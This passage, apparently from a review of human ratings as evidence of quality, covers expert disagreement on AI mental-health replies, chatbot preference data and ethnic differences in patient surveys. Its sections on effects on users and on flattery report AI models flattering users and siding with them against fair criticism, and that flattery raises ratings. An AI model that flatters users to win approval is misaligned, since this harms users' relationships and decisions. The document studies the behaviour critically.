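The psychiatrists also disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. Their scores differed from their average by about 0.60 points for replies that risked encouraging suicidal thoughts or hallucinations, and by 0.46 for replies about ADHD. The difference between the two figures is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

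Interviews afterwards suggested why the experts disagreed. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply might drive them away. Expert C wanted replies to take account of the user's culture. On boundaries, Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy, while Expert C gave high marks only if the AI explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert C gave a 2 for boundaries to 163 of the 170 replies that Expert A had given a 4.

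Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which neither expert believes is right. Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average more stable but wouldn't resolve the disagreement. A panel would need about 42 psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.8 on boundaries, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. Its average would still depend on how many thought like Expert A and how many like Expert C, so a developer could change the "correct" answer by recruiting a different mix.

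The correlations are low partly because the psychiatrists differed in strictness. The intraclass correlation that Jafari and colleagues used falls when one rater gives consistently lower marks than another, even if they rank the answers identically. For example, if replies differ in quality with a standard deviation of half a point and one psychiatrist always marks a full point lower than the other, the correlation is only 0.33. If the psychiatrists had instead chosen between pairs of replies, strictness would not have affected the results, but they would still have disagreed about what makes a reply good.

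Jafari and colleagues doubt that more practice or discussion would resolve the disagreements, because one expert would have to give up a defensible view. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." That seems right about values, but a better questionnaire could separate values from facts. Raters could record whether a reply states that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. All three psychiatrists could probably agree on those answers, and the developer would then have to decide openly how much each item matters. The study had only three raters, all trained in the US. Each scored every reply once, so the results can't show whether a rater would give the same reply the same score again.

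Expert judgement can be useful even when experts disagree. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of a tool that advises clinicians, physicians agreed only weakly on whether a clinician had made an error (kappa 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Across many cases, their ratings still showed that the tool reduced treatment errors by 12.7% (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 18.3%). Physicians who are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient can detect a difference like this because their errors largely cancel out, but they also need a shared standard, which the three psychiatrists lacked.

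### Effects on the user

Even an answer that satisfies experts may not help the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this for *sycophancy*, an AI model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. They first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had blamed the writer. The 11 AI models they tested took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

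They then ran three experiments to find out how people respond to this kind of support. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined that they were in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take one side or the other. Participants then gave answers on seven-point scales. The table shows how the approving reply changed the results compared with the critical one:

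| Measure | First imagined conflict study | Second imagined conflict study | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Approval from the AI raised quality ratings by 9–15% and reduced willingness to repair the relationship by 28%, 21% and 10% in the three studies. Participants also trusted the approving AI more and were more willing to use it again. When they wrote letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

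In the second study, the researchers told half of the participants that a human had written the reply. Participants rated the same replies lower when they thought an AI had written them, but this did not protect them, because approval changed their intentions by about the same amount either way.

This is stronger evidence than the link between patients' satisfaction and deaths because the researchers assigned the replies at random, so illness or a cheerful temperament can't explain the results. But neither reply was neutral. In a 2025 preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues), the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some people may have rated it low because it was harsh, and a tactful reply that explained the other person's view might have scored better. The researchers didn't include a neutral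 group, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

It is also uncertain whether the critical advice was right. For the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think an apology was due. For the real ones, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations and nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study also measured only what people intended to do. Asking participants a month later whether the relationship had recovered would have provided better evidence about outcomes.

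Even with these doubts, the ratings would be a poor guide for a developer who wanted an AI to give good advice about quarrels. People's ratings depend partly on whether the advice took their side, and they may not realise this. According to the preprint, participants called the approving AI objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

### Substance and flattery in ordinary conversations

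The replies in Cheng's experiments differed sharply in how much they supported the user. In most comparisons, that difference is smaller and other qualities matter too. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports how often such qualities influence choices in ordinary conversations. In this project, people compare two anonymous chatbots. By June 2026, it had collected 50,769 comparisons with a clear winner, covering 51 models.

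Prolific sells access to human raters, so it benefits if people trust the raters' judgement. Its report is not peer reviewed, and Prolific hasn't released the conversations, so outsiders can't check how it classified them. AI judges scored the answers for features such as effectiveness and flattery. If these judges rate confident answers as effective when they are not, the results will make human choices look better than they are.

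Prolific used features of conversations to predict which chatbot people would choose. Its predictions were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and more elaborate methods barely helped. In one attempt, an AI model read people's choices and suggested features that might explain them. When the AI scored conversations for those features without knowing which chatbot had won, the predictions got slightly worse. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a model reached a similar limit, correctly predicting about 68% of people's choices between long answers.

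A limit of 66% could mean that the programs failed to detect something that people noticed, or that people's choices were partly arbitrary. If one answer were clearly better in 40% of comparisons and people chose it 90% of the time, but they chose at random in the other 60%, even a program that always identified the better answer would match people's choices only 66% of the time (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5). Prolific plans to ask the same people to judge the same comparisons twice, which would help distinguish these explanations.

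People also rate each conversation on four qualities, including task performance and communication style, and choose an overall winner. Prolific found that a single factor explained 65% of the variation in these five ratings, which it interprets as a halo effect. That is likely, but a chatbot that is good at one thing may also be good at others, which would produce a shared factor without a halo effect.

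Hosking and colleagues found more direct evidence by showing annotators some answers that a model had written to a different question. These answers were irrelevant, but their facts were no less accurate. The annotators still marked more factual errors in them, apparently because they had already decided the answers were bad. The halo in HUMAINE is not complete, though, since people preferred the overall loser on at least one quality in about 17% of comparisons.

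The single factor explains 65% of the variation, and predictions are right 66% of the time. These figures measure different things, although Prolific suspects that their similarity is no coincidence. If people based all five ratings on one impression, the factor would explain 100% of the variation, but a program that couldn't tell what had caused the impression would still be right only half the time.

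The most favourable result comes from Prolific, which found that more effective answers won without relying on length or flattery 2.49 times as often as less effective answers won while being longer or more flattering. If the first kind of win was always over a longer or more flattering answer, the more effective answer won about 71% of such comparisons. That is much better than chance, but other figures in the report suggest that roughly three quarters of wins were of neither kind.

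Flattery still helped when Prolific pooled all comparisons. An answer one standard deviation more flattering than its rival had 1.33 times the odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. Flattery may not explain all of this advantage, because a strong model might win for its accuracy and also happen to flatter people more.

To separate the two, Prolific added each model's general strength to the Bradley–Terry formula. In simplified form:

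P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + b × d)))

Here sA and sB are the strengths of the two models, estimated from all their comparisons. The difference in flattery between the two answers, in standard deviations, is d, and exp(b) is the odds ratio for flattery. In effect, b shows whether a model does better than usual against the same opponent when its answer is more flattering than usual. With this control, the odds ratio fell to 1.12, which means that an answer one standard deviation more flattering than its rival has a 53% chance of winning an otherwise even contest.

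The pooled ratio (1.33) was higher than the controlled one (1.12), so the more flattering answers must have tended to come from models that win more often. Prolific attributes the difference to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but that would have made the pooled ratio lower than the controlled one. Suppose that flattery makes no difference and a strong model beats a weak one 70% of the time. If the strong model gives the more flattering answer in 60% of contests, the more flattering answer wins 54% of them (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). If the weak model gives the more flattering answer in 60% of contests, the more flattering answer wins 46%.

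The lower figure may not be the true effect either. A model that always flatters may win more often because of it, and the formula would count those wins as general strength. Errors in the AI judges' flattery scores could also make the effect look smaller than it is. So the 1.12 is better evidence that flattery helps than of how much it helps.

With the same control, an answer that was one standard deviation more effective had 1.28 times the odds of winning, so effectiveness mattered more than flattery. Answers that expressed appropriate uncertainty did slightly worse than overconfident ones, with an odds ratio of 0.91. This matches what Hosking and colleagues found with much older models.

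Longer answers had no advantage in HUMAINE (odds ratio 0.96), but they tended to win in *SciArena* (2025), which collects people's choices between answers about scientific literature. *SciArena* also cites a stronger preference for length on three other comparison websites. The tasks, models and ways of measuring length all differed, so preference for length may depend on the setting.

### What raters can check

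On *Search Arena* (2025), where people compare AI models that search the web, answers with more citations tended to win, even when the cited sources were irrelevant. The estimated effect was 0.29 for citations that supported the answer's claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claims had no significant effect. People seem to have treated citations as a sign of reliability without opening them.

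Raters in SciArena, by contrast, clearly preferred answers whose citations were relevant and matched the claims. This may be because people who ask about scientific literature already know some of it or are more used to following up references.

Readers can notice some faults without knowing the subject, such as a cited source that is missing from the reference list. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people were less likely to choose an answer when the citations in its text did not match its reference list. But an answer whose citations all match can still misreport its sources.

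Developers can help raters spot more faults by giving them the relevant source. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators saw the source text beside two conversations that ended in different answers. They called 39 of the 96 comparisons ties. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times, or 72% (95% confidence interval 59% to 82%). This is encouraging, but an AI judge gave the correctness scores, and the study had no group without the source text, so it doesn't show how much the text helped.

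Preference is good evidence of quality when raters can check what matters. Readers are the best judges of whether an explanation was clear to them, and someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see whether it works. The same person may like a wrong answer about tax just as much and not learn of the error until the tax office contacts them. A developer who wants accurate tax answers needs raters who know the rules or have time to look them up. Even experts may be unable to judge advice about a quarrel until they know the outcome.

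## Why patient groups give different scores

Some groups of patients give lower scores than others year after year, but most comparisons between ratings and other evidence treat the raters as one population. In England, South Asian patients report worse communication with their GPs than White British patients do. In the US, *Racial And Ethnic Disparities In Patient Experience Of Care Among Nonelderly Medicaid Managed Care Enrollees* (Nguyen, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 242,274 members of Medicaid plans, which provide public insurance for people on low incomes. On four measures of experience, Black members scored 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points lower than White members after adjustment, and Asian American and Pacific Islander members scored 9.0 to 17.4 points lower. *Leveraging Learning Health Systems to Address Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Veteran Patient Experience*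 describes similar gaps among US military veterans.

One group of patients may give a health service lower scores because it treats them worse, or because they answer the questionnaire differently. A manager who assumes the wrong explanation could dismiss real complaints or try to fix a difference in care that doesn't exist.

### Three explanations for a gap

Suppose that White British patients at a practice give the doctor an average of 85 out of 100 for listening, and Pakistani patients give 80. There are three broad explanations:

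- **Different care.** The doctor listens less carefully to Pakistani patients, perhaps because they don't share a first language.
- **Different standards.** The doctor listens equally well to everyone, but Pakistani patients expect more.
- **Different use of the scale.** Both groups think equally well of the doctor's listening, but Pakistani patients are less willing to tick the top box.

These correspond to perceived quality, expectations and response style in the model of a rating, and they can offset each other.

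*Understanding negative feedback from South Asian patients* (Burt, Abel and colleagues, 2016) notes that about half of the gap in England arises because South Asian patients are concentrated in practices with low scores. This half probably reflects different care, since such calculations adjust for patients' ethnicity when comparing practices. The other half is a difference between patients of the same practice, and any of the three explanations could account for it. Nguyen's Medicaid gaps were also mostly between members of the same plan, although people in one plan may see very different doctors.

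The type of question offers another clue. Trenchard, Mc Grath-Lone and Ward (2016), in *Ethnic variation in cancer patients' ratings of information provision, communication and overall care*, analysed a survey of 68,737 cancer patients in England. The table compares an overall rating with a report of something that staff did or didn't do:

| Patients | Rated overall care "very good" or "excellent" | Received an explanation of side effects they could understand |
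|---|---|---|
| White British | 89.6% | 75.2% |
| Indian | 72.4% | 69.3% |
| Pakistani | 73.4% | 73.7% |
| Bangladeshi | 54.2% | 45.7% |
| Other Asian | 81.0% | 75.9% |

Pakistani patients were 16 percentage points less likely than White British patients to rate their care highly, but only 1.5 points less likely to say that side effects were clearly explained. They may have had higher standards or been less willing to use the top of the scale, but other parts of their care may also have been worse. On questions about diagnostic tests, for example, an average of 76.9% of Pakistani patients gave positive answers, compared with 84.6% of White British patients.

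Figures also vary within the "Asian" category, from 54.2% to 81.0%, with an overall figure of 73.6%. However, the Bangladeshi percentages each come from fewer than 50 people.

### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance, the condition for a fair comparison between groups, has a short mathematical form:

P(score | quality, group) = P(score | quality)

The vertical bar means "given", so once we know the quality a patient perceived, also knowing their group doesn't help us predict the score. Suppose two groups of patients both perceive the quality of a doctor's listening as 75 out of 100. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other tick "very good", the survey lacks invariance. An invariant survey can still give the groups different average scores, and if one group really gets worse care, its average should be lower.

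Researchers can't observe perceived quality, so they check the equation indirectly by comparing the answers to each question with the answers to the others. A question has *differential item functioning* if people from different groups answer it differently even though they are at the same level on whatever the questionnaire measures. *Establishing language and ethnic equivalence for health-related quality of life item banks* found an example in a questionnaire on physical functioning. Chinese respondents were more likely to agree that they could use chopsticks than Malay and Indian respondents with the same physical ability. The question measured familiarity with chopsticks as well as physical functioning.

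This method can't detect a shift that affects every question equally. Suppose one group of patients gives average scores of 70 for listening, 75 for explaining and 80 for taking enough time. Another group thinks its care was equally good but marks every question 10 points higher, giving 80, 85 and 90. The pattern across questions is the same, so the test detects no problem and the higher scores look like the result of better care. If the second group had marked only explaining higher, its scores would have been 70, 85 and 80, and explaining would have stood out.

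The same problem appears in the equations behind these tests. In a simple version, the average answer to question j from patients who perceive quality q is:

average answer = aj + bj × q

aj is how easily people give question j a high score, and bj is how strongly the answer depends on quality. If a group answers every question as though quality were q + d instead of q, its average answer becomes aj + bj × (q + d). Patients who really perceived a quality of q + d would give the same answers, so we can't distinguish the two groups from their answers alone.

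Ahmedov, Pourat and colleagues (2021) tested a CAHPS survey of US clinics for invariance between Asian and White patients in *Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (CAHPS®) survey of experiences with ambulatory healthcare*. The full dataset had 266,327 respondents. The researchers checked three increasingly strict conditions:

- *Configural invariance* means that the same questions belong together in both groups, so that questions about waiting, for example, form one cluster.
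- *Metric invariance* means that a given change in the underlying quality changes the answers by the same amount in both groups. In the equation, each question has the same b.
- *Scalar invariance* means that people at the same underlying level also give the same answers. Each question has the same a as well as the same b.

The survey met all three conditions. Asian patients had lower adjusted scores than White patients for access to care (72.1, compared with 79.1) and for the helpfulness of office staff (92.7, compared with 94.9), but not for doctors' communication. Ahmedov and colleagues concluded that differences in care probably explained the lower scores.

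That conclusion is too strong, because the test wouldn't detect a shift across all the questions about access. There were also about 40 White respondents for every Asian one, and overall measures of fit give more weight to larger groups, so they could look good even if the model described Asian patients less well. Asian patients didn't give lower scores for communication, which is the best evidence against a general habit of marking low. But the questions about access had different answer options, from "never" to "always", and Asian patients may have had higher standards for waiting times in particular.

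Invariance tests sometimes fail. *The psychometric properties of the subscales of the GHQ-28 in a multi-ethnic maternal sample* compared women who completed a mental health questionnaire in English or Mirpuri, a language many British Pakistani families speak. For the same change in underlying health, answers to one question about physical symptoms changed by 0.39 points more, on a 4-point scale, among Pakistani women who answered in English than among women who answered in Mirpuri.

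For the English GP Patient Survey, Burt and colleagues cite an analysis that found no such differences between South Asian and White British patients. One group could still give lower scores than the other across the whole survey for equally good care. To detect this, researchers have to show both groups the same care.

### Identical consultations, different scores

Burt and colleagues made 16 films of GP consultations, based on real appointments and performed by professional actors. The patients in the films had a persistent cough, a perforated eardrum, a painful elbow or general numbness. For each complaint, the doctor communicated well in one script and badly in another. A White British cast and a South Asian cast each performed every script. Three clinicians scored the communication out of 10, giving the poor consultations 0.6 to 2.4 and the good ones 5.1 to 8.4.

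Interviewers visited 564 White British and 564 Pakistani adults at home. Each person watched three films and answered five questions from the GP Patient Survey about each one, such as how good the doctor was at listening. The researchers converted the answers to a score from 0 to 100.

Pakistani viewers gave the films higher scores than White British viewers did, with averages of 67.3 and 57.4. After adjusting for the film and for the viewer's age, gender, health and local deprivation, the difference was 11.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 13.5). Pakistani viewers' scores should have been lower if Pakistani patients' low scores in the national survey came from higher standards or a reluctance to tick the top box.

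The difference depended heavily on the viewer's age and on the quality of the consultation:

| Age of viewers | Extra points from Pakistani viewers, good communication | Extra points from Pakistani viewers, poor communication |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | −1.3 | 10.3 |
| 35–44 | 1.0 | 16.3 |
| 55–64 | 3.3 | 22.4 |
| 75 and over | 5.7 | 28.5 |

The rise with age looks regular because the researchers assumed in their model that the difference changes by the same amount from each age group to the next. The real pattern may be less even.

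The 11-point gap therefore came mostly from the bad consultations, which Pakistani viewers scored much more leniently than White British viewers did. The two groups mostly agreed about the good ones. Reluctance to criticise a doctor would produce this pattern, and so would lower expectations of doctors. Viewers who missed some of the dialogue might also overlook the doctor's faults, although the interviewers chose only people who felt confident about understanding short videos in English. The experiment rules out differences in care as the cause, but it can't show whether the groups had different standards or used the scale differently.

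The Pakistani viewers also lived in more deprived areas, with 82% in the most deprived fifth, compared with 14% of the White British viewers. The researchers adjusted for deprivation and found no sign that the difference in scores between the groups varied with it. But only 19 of the 564 Pakistani viewers lived in the three least deprived fifths, so there were few people from similar areas to compare.

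### From the films to real care

In the national survey, Pakistani patients give scores 3.1 points lower than White British patients of the same practice, after adjustment for age, gender, deprivation and health. Suppose that the 11-point generosity in the experiment applies there too. Then:

gap in scores = difference in care + difference in rating

−3.1 = difference in care + 11.0

difference in care = −14.1

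Pakistani patients would be getting communication that was about 14 points worse, and most of the deficit would not show up in the survey scores. This figure leaves out the effect of being registered with a worse practice, because it compares patients within the same practice.

However, the 11-point difference may not apply to real consultations. About half of the films showed poor communication, and the average difference depends on that proportion. For viewers aged 45–54, the estimated difference was 2.2 points for good consultations and 19.4 for poor ones. An equal mix gives an average of 10.8, close to the overall result. If only one in ten real consultations were poor, the average would be 3.9 (0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 19.4), and the deficit in care would be 7 points instead of 14.

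Nobody knows the right proportion of good to poor scripts, and many real consultations probably fall between the two. Trained observers gave real consultations at low-rated English practices a median score of 4.3 out of 10, which is higher than the score of any poor film and lower than that of any good one.

The viewers in the experiment also gave their answers aloud to an interviewer, which may have made them more polite, whereas patients usually complete the national survey alone. This would distort the comparison only if it affected one group more than the other. Viewers were also judging someone else's appointment, and people tend to be more critical of care they watch than of their own. In the experiment, 26.6% of answers were "poor" or "very poor", compared with 2.6% in the national survey. The experiment also left out people who couldn't follow the films in English. That matters less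 for interpreting the survey, since 99.8% of its respondents answer in English, but it matters a great deal for understanding how all Pakistani patients fare.

These objections cast more doubt on the size of the estimated deficit than on its direction. If the two groups were receiving equal care, Pakistani patients would have to rate the same care 3.1 points lower than White British patients in the survey, although they rated it higher in the experiment. The interviewers might explain that reversal for good consultations if they raised Pakistani viewers' scores by about 5 points more than White British viewers' at ages 45–54. For poor consultations, the difference would have to be more than 22 points, which is hard to believe. Burt and colleagues conclude that Pakistani patients do experience worse communication, but they don't claim to know how much worse.

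### An experiment that found no clear difference

A more recent experiment seems to contradict these results. He, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Ethnicity and clinical empathy in primary care consultations*, showed 274 UK adults one of four films in which a patient with knee pain sees a GP. In the "enhanced" films the doctor was warm and optimistic, and in the "standard" ones the doctor showed little empathy. All the actors were White. The viewers answered ten questions about the doctor's empathy, for a total between 10 and 50:

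| Viewers | Number | Standard consultation | Enhanced consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88 | 16.1 | 44.9 |
| Black British | 63 | 19.1 | 44.9 |
| South Asian | 68 | 19.5 | 46.1 |
| East Asian | 55 | 22.1 | 44.6 |

All four ethnic groups rated the enhanced consultation far higher, and differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.109). The results were about four times as likely under a statistical model with no effect of ethnicity as under one with such an effect, which the researchers describe as moderate evidence that there is none. In written comments, the groups praised and criticised similar things, such as whether the doctor paid attention and explained the options.

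The two experiments differed in many ways:

| | Burt and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers compared with White viewers | 564 Pakistani adults | 68 South Asian, 63 Black British and 55 East Asian adults |
| Age | About half were 55 or over | Average of 39.7 |
| Recruitment | At home, with most Pakistani viewers in deprived areas | Through Prolific, with most viewers having a degree |
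| How they answered | Aloud, to an interviewer | Alone, online |
| Films per viewer | Three | One |
| Questions | Five on communication, from "very poor" to "very good" | Ten on empathy, from "poor" to "excellent" |
| Size of difference the study was designed to detect | 3.1 points out of 100 | A medium-sized effect |

The two experiments differ less in their results than in their conclusions. When scores are converted to a 100-point scale, South Asian viewers in He's experiment rated the enhanced consultation 3.0 points higher than White viewers did, and the standard one 8.3 points higher. As in the earlier experiment, the difference was larger when communication was worse. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the 8.3-point difference runs from about −1.5 to 18. This interval includes zero, but also the 16.3-point difference that Burt and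 colleagues estimated for people aged 35–44 who watched a poor consultation.

All three minority groups rated the standard consultation higher than White viewers did. Together, they scored it 4.0 points higher on the original scale, and a simple test on the published figures suggests that a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. This comparison needs replication, because it was chosen after the averages already looked different. But it casts doubt on the researchers' claim to have ruled out differences in how ethnic groups perceive the same behaviour. Their main test averaged across both films, which would dilute an effect that appears mostly in one.

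The viewers in He's study were also younger and more educated than those in Burt's, and nobody was listening to their answers. Any of these factors could make the difference in scores smaller. An experiment that randomly assigned people to answer online or to an interviewer would show how much politeness raised the scores.

Burt and colleagues also cite a US experiment that used mostly written descriptions of medical encounters in an online survey. African-American, Latino and White respondents didn't differ in how they rated doctors' communication on a scale from "always" to "never", and the researchers concluded that gaps on such questions in national surveys probably reflect real differences in experience. The English experiment, which used films, asked how *good* the doctor was. Answers about how often something happens may be less affected by differences in standards. But the two experiments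 also studied different ethnic groups in different countries, so we can't tell whether the wording explains the different results.

### Answering in Spanish

The same person might give different scores in different languages, because translated answer options may not mean quite the same thing. Fowler, Brenner and colleagues (2022), in *How responding in Spanish affects CAHPS results*, examined 2,850 surveys from patients of community health centres in Connecticut. Each questionnaire contained both languages, and patients chose which to use. The table shows adjusted averages on a scale from 0 to 10:

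| | Non-Hispanic, in English | Hispanic, in English | Hispanic, in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating of the doctor or other provider | 8.45 | 8.65 | 9.04 |
| Helpful and respectful office staff | 7.84 | 7.82 | 8.37 |
| Timely appointments and information | 6.91 | 6.89 | 7.38 |
| Communication | 8.56 | 8.63 | 8.89 |
| Coordination of care | 7.46 | 7.62 | 7.30 |

Patients who answered in Spanish gave higher scores than non-Hispanic patients on everything except coordination, where no difference was statistically significant. Hispanic patients who answered in English gave similar scores to non-Hispanic patients, so ethnicity alone doesn't explain the pattern. Language may not be the cause either, because people who choose to answer in Spanish may have moved to the US more recently and be used to different health care.

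Fowler and colleagues describe the differences as too small to be important, but they judge scores out of 10 by a standard for 100-point scales, which treats 1 point as small and 3 points as medium. The difference of 0.59 in the overall rating is equivalent to 5.9 points out of 100, nearly twice the threshold for a medium difference.

The researchers tested three possible reasons for the higher scores. One was that Spanish speakers prefer extreme answers, as some earlier studies had found. The researchers rejected this explanation because, in 36 comparisons with people who answered in English, Spanish speakers chose "always" significantly more often in only 4 and less often in 10. This result is puzzling because "always" is the most favourable answer, and the paper doesn't explain how the same people could still have higher average scores.

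The translation of "usually" as *la mayoría de las veces* ("most of the time") does not explain the higher scores, because Hispanic patients chose the two versions at significantly different rates on only 5 of 18 questions. The translation of a question about patients' own health may have been a bigger problem. Among people who answered in Spanish, 46% described their health as *regular*, while only 29% of Hispanic patients who answered in English chose the equivalent, "fair". Those who answered in Spanish may have been less healthy, or *regular* may sound less negative than "fair".

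The remaining possibility was that Spanish speakers judge similar experiences more favourably. To test this, the study compared overall ratings from people who gave similar reports about appointments, communication, coordination and staff. Spanish speakers still rated their provider higher, at 8.88 compared with 8.53 for non-Hispanic patients. By this estimate, about 60% of the 0.59-point difference remained after accounting for what patients reported.

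This suggests that Spanish speakers have different standards or use the scale differently, but doesn't prove it. The clinics may have treated them especially well in ways the other questions missed. If so, correcting the scores for language would penalise clinics for good work. By contrast, Fowler and colleagues cite a study of older Hispanic people in which answers in English were more positive than answers in Spanish on 7 of 9 questions.

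### Doctors who share a patient's language or ethnicity

If a group's low scores came only from a fixed rating habit, they would be equally low whoever the doctor was. Ahmed, Abel and colleagues (2015) provide evidence on this in *Does the availability of a South Asian language in practices improve reports*, which links the GP Patient Survey to an official website listing the languages doctors speak at each practice in England. They focused on 1,068 practices run by a single GP, where patients were more likely to have seen the doctor who spoke the South Asian language.

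The table shows how South Asian patients' scores for communication differed from White British patients' scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Patients | Doctor speaks a matching language | No matching language |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistani | −0.2 | −2.7 |
| Bangladeshi | +4.5 | −3.3 |
| Indian | −1.5 | −2.1 |

The gap for Pakistani patients almost disappeared at practices that offered a matching language. The estimate for Bangladeshi patients, +4.5, is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 10.1) because few practices offered Bengali. A matching language made little difference for Indian patients, perhaps because India has so many languages that the researchers' matches were often wrong. Such gaps between patient groups are large compared with the differences between practices. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a 3-point deficit is like attending a practice at the 31st percentile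 for communication instead of an average one.

A fixed rating habit can't explain these results. The most obvious explanation is that people communicate better in a language they know well. But doctors who speak Urdu may also understand their Pakistani patients' culture better, or patients may trust these doctors more because of bad experiences elsewhere. Patients may also rate a doctor from their own community generously. The practices could differ in other ways, but to explain the results, those differences would need to affect South Asian patients more than White British ones.

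The films provide some evidence against simple favouritism. Pakistani viewers gave higher scores than White British viewers, and the gap was similar whether the doctor and patient on screen were South Asian or White British (p = 0.53). But everyone in the films spoke English, and the viewers had no relationship with the doctor.

If Pakistani patients are as generous in the survey as they were in the experiment, a gap of −0.2 means that their higher marks cancel out their worse experiences, not that they receive equal care. The 2.5-point improvement where a language is available is easier to interpret because it compares Pakistani patients with each other, so constant generosity would raise both sets of scores equally.

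The survey also misses many of the patients who face the greatest language barriers. Only 337 of nearly two million respondents completed the questionnaire in a South Asian language, although translations were available. Mirpuri and Sylheti, the main languages of many Pakistani and Bangladeshi families in Britain, have no agreed written form. Ahmed and colleagues therefore think the real gaps are probably larger than the survey shows.

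*Association of Racial/Ethnic and Gender Concordance Between Patients and Physicians With Patient Experience Ratings* (Takeshita, Wang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 117,589 Press Ganey surveys from the University of Pennsylvania's clinics. Among patients who belonged to the same broad ethnic group as their doctor, 87.6% gave the top score for likelihood of recommending the doctor, compared with 82.1% of other patients.

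That 5.5-point gap is misleading because 97% of the matching pairs were White patients with White doctors, and White patients gave higher scores to doctors of every group. After adjustment, patients whose doctor was from another group had 0.88 times the odds of giving the top score, which would lower a rate of 87.6% by about 1.5 points.

The effect also varied between groups. Among Black patients, 82.4% gave the top score to Black doctors, 78.3% to White doctors and 76.2% to Asian doctors, and Black doctors' lead over both groups remained significant after adjustment. Asian and Hispanic patients showed no significant preference. The "Asian" category was very broad, so a patient and doctor in it might not share a language or culture. Having a doctor of the same gender made no difference for anyone.

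We can't tell from these scores whether Black patients got better care from Black doctors or rated them more generously. White patients' odds of giving the top score were 0.87 times as high for Asian doctors as for White doctors, and prejudice could explain some of that difference. Any group difference in rating can be unfair to doctors as well as patients. Among Asian patients, 73.4% gave the top score, compared with 87.4% of White patients, so a doctor with mostly Asian patients will tend to score lower than one with mostly White patients.

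### Experience and survival in different groups

Researchers can also test whether scores predict the same outcomes in every group. If a score measures access to care equally well for everyone, and access affects survival, we might expect people with higher scores to live longer whatever their ethnicity. Ochoa-Dominguez, Pickering and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Healthcare Experiences Are Associated with Colorectal Cancer Mortality but only for Specific Racial Groups* by linking CAHPS answers from older Americans with colorectal cancer to records of their deaths from any cause.

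They compared four experience scores across White, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, but deliberately didn't compare overall ratings from 0 to 10 across those groups. Earlier research, they explained, had found such comparisons invalid. (Ahmedov's tests, by contrast, had supported comparing a 0-to-10 rating between Asian and White patients.)

Only one score was significantly linked to survival in any group. Among Black patients, each 3-point increase in the score for getting needed care was associated with a 3% lower death rate (p = 0.003). If the relationship holds across the scale, a patient who scored 30 points higher would have a death rate about 26% lower (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74).

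A result this strong could still be due to chance. Four scores in four groups give 16 possible links. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, at least one would reach p = 0.003 about 5% of the time. When the researchers split patients by how long after diagnosis they had answered the survey, no link was significant in any group. But the split halved the samples, and there were only 389 Black patients before the split, so a real link could easily have lost significance.

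The findings also don't show that the score is valid for Black patients and invalid for everyone else. Two groups can have similar underlying effects even if the result is significant in only one. The link between scores and survival could also differ between groups for reasons unrelated to how people answer. For example, if most White patients already get the treatment they need, small differences in their scores may have little to do with survival. A low score from a Black patient may more often mean that the patient missed necessary treatment, if Black patients face more serious delays.

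Illness also complicates the comparison. Patients answered about four years after diagnosis on average, so the study left out those who died early. The questions covered all their medical care, not just their cancer treatment. If illness raises scores, as it may have done in the research on satisfaction and deaths, it could hide a benefit of good access or even make it look like a harm. Ochoa-Dominguez and colleagues cite an earlier lung cancer study in which Hispanic patients who reported better experiences had a higher risk of death, but this doesn't establish that good care harmed them.

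Researchers could test whether the score measures access equally well for each group by comparing it with something more closely related to access than death is. For example, they could use appointment records, which show how long each patient waited for a scan or an operation. If Black and White patients who had waited equally long gave different scores for getting needed care, that would be much more direct evidence of a difference in how the two groups rate access.

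## How rater groups differ when they judge AI answers

People who rate chatbots often choose what to ask, so two groups can score a chatbot differently without disagreeing about any answer. Suppose older and younger people both prefer chatbot A to chatbot B in 60% of conversations about health and 40% of conversations about creative writing. If older people talk about health 70% of the time and creative writing 30%, and younger people do the reverse, A wins 54% of comparisons among older people (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) and 46% among younger ones. A developer who mistook this for a difference in taste might change A's tone for younger users instead of improving its creative writing.

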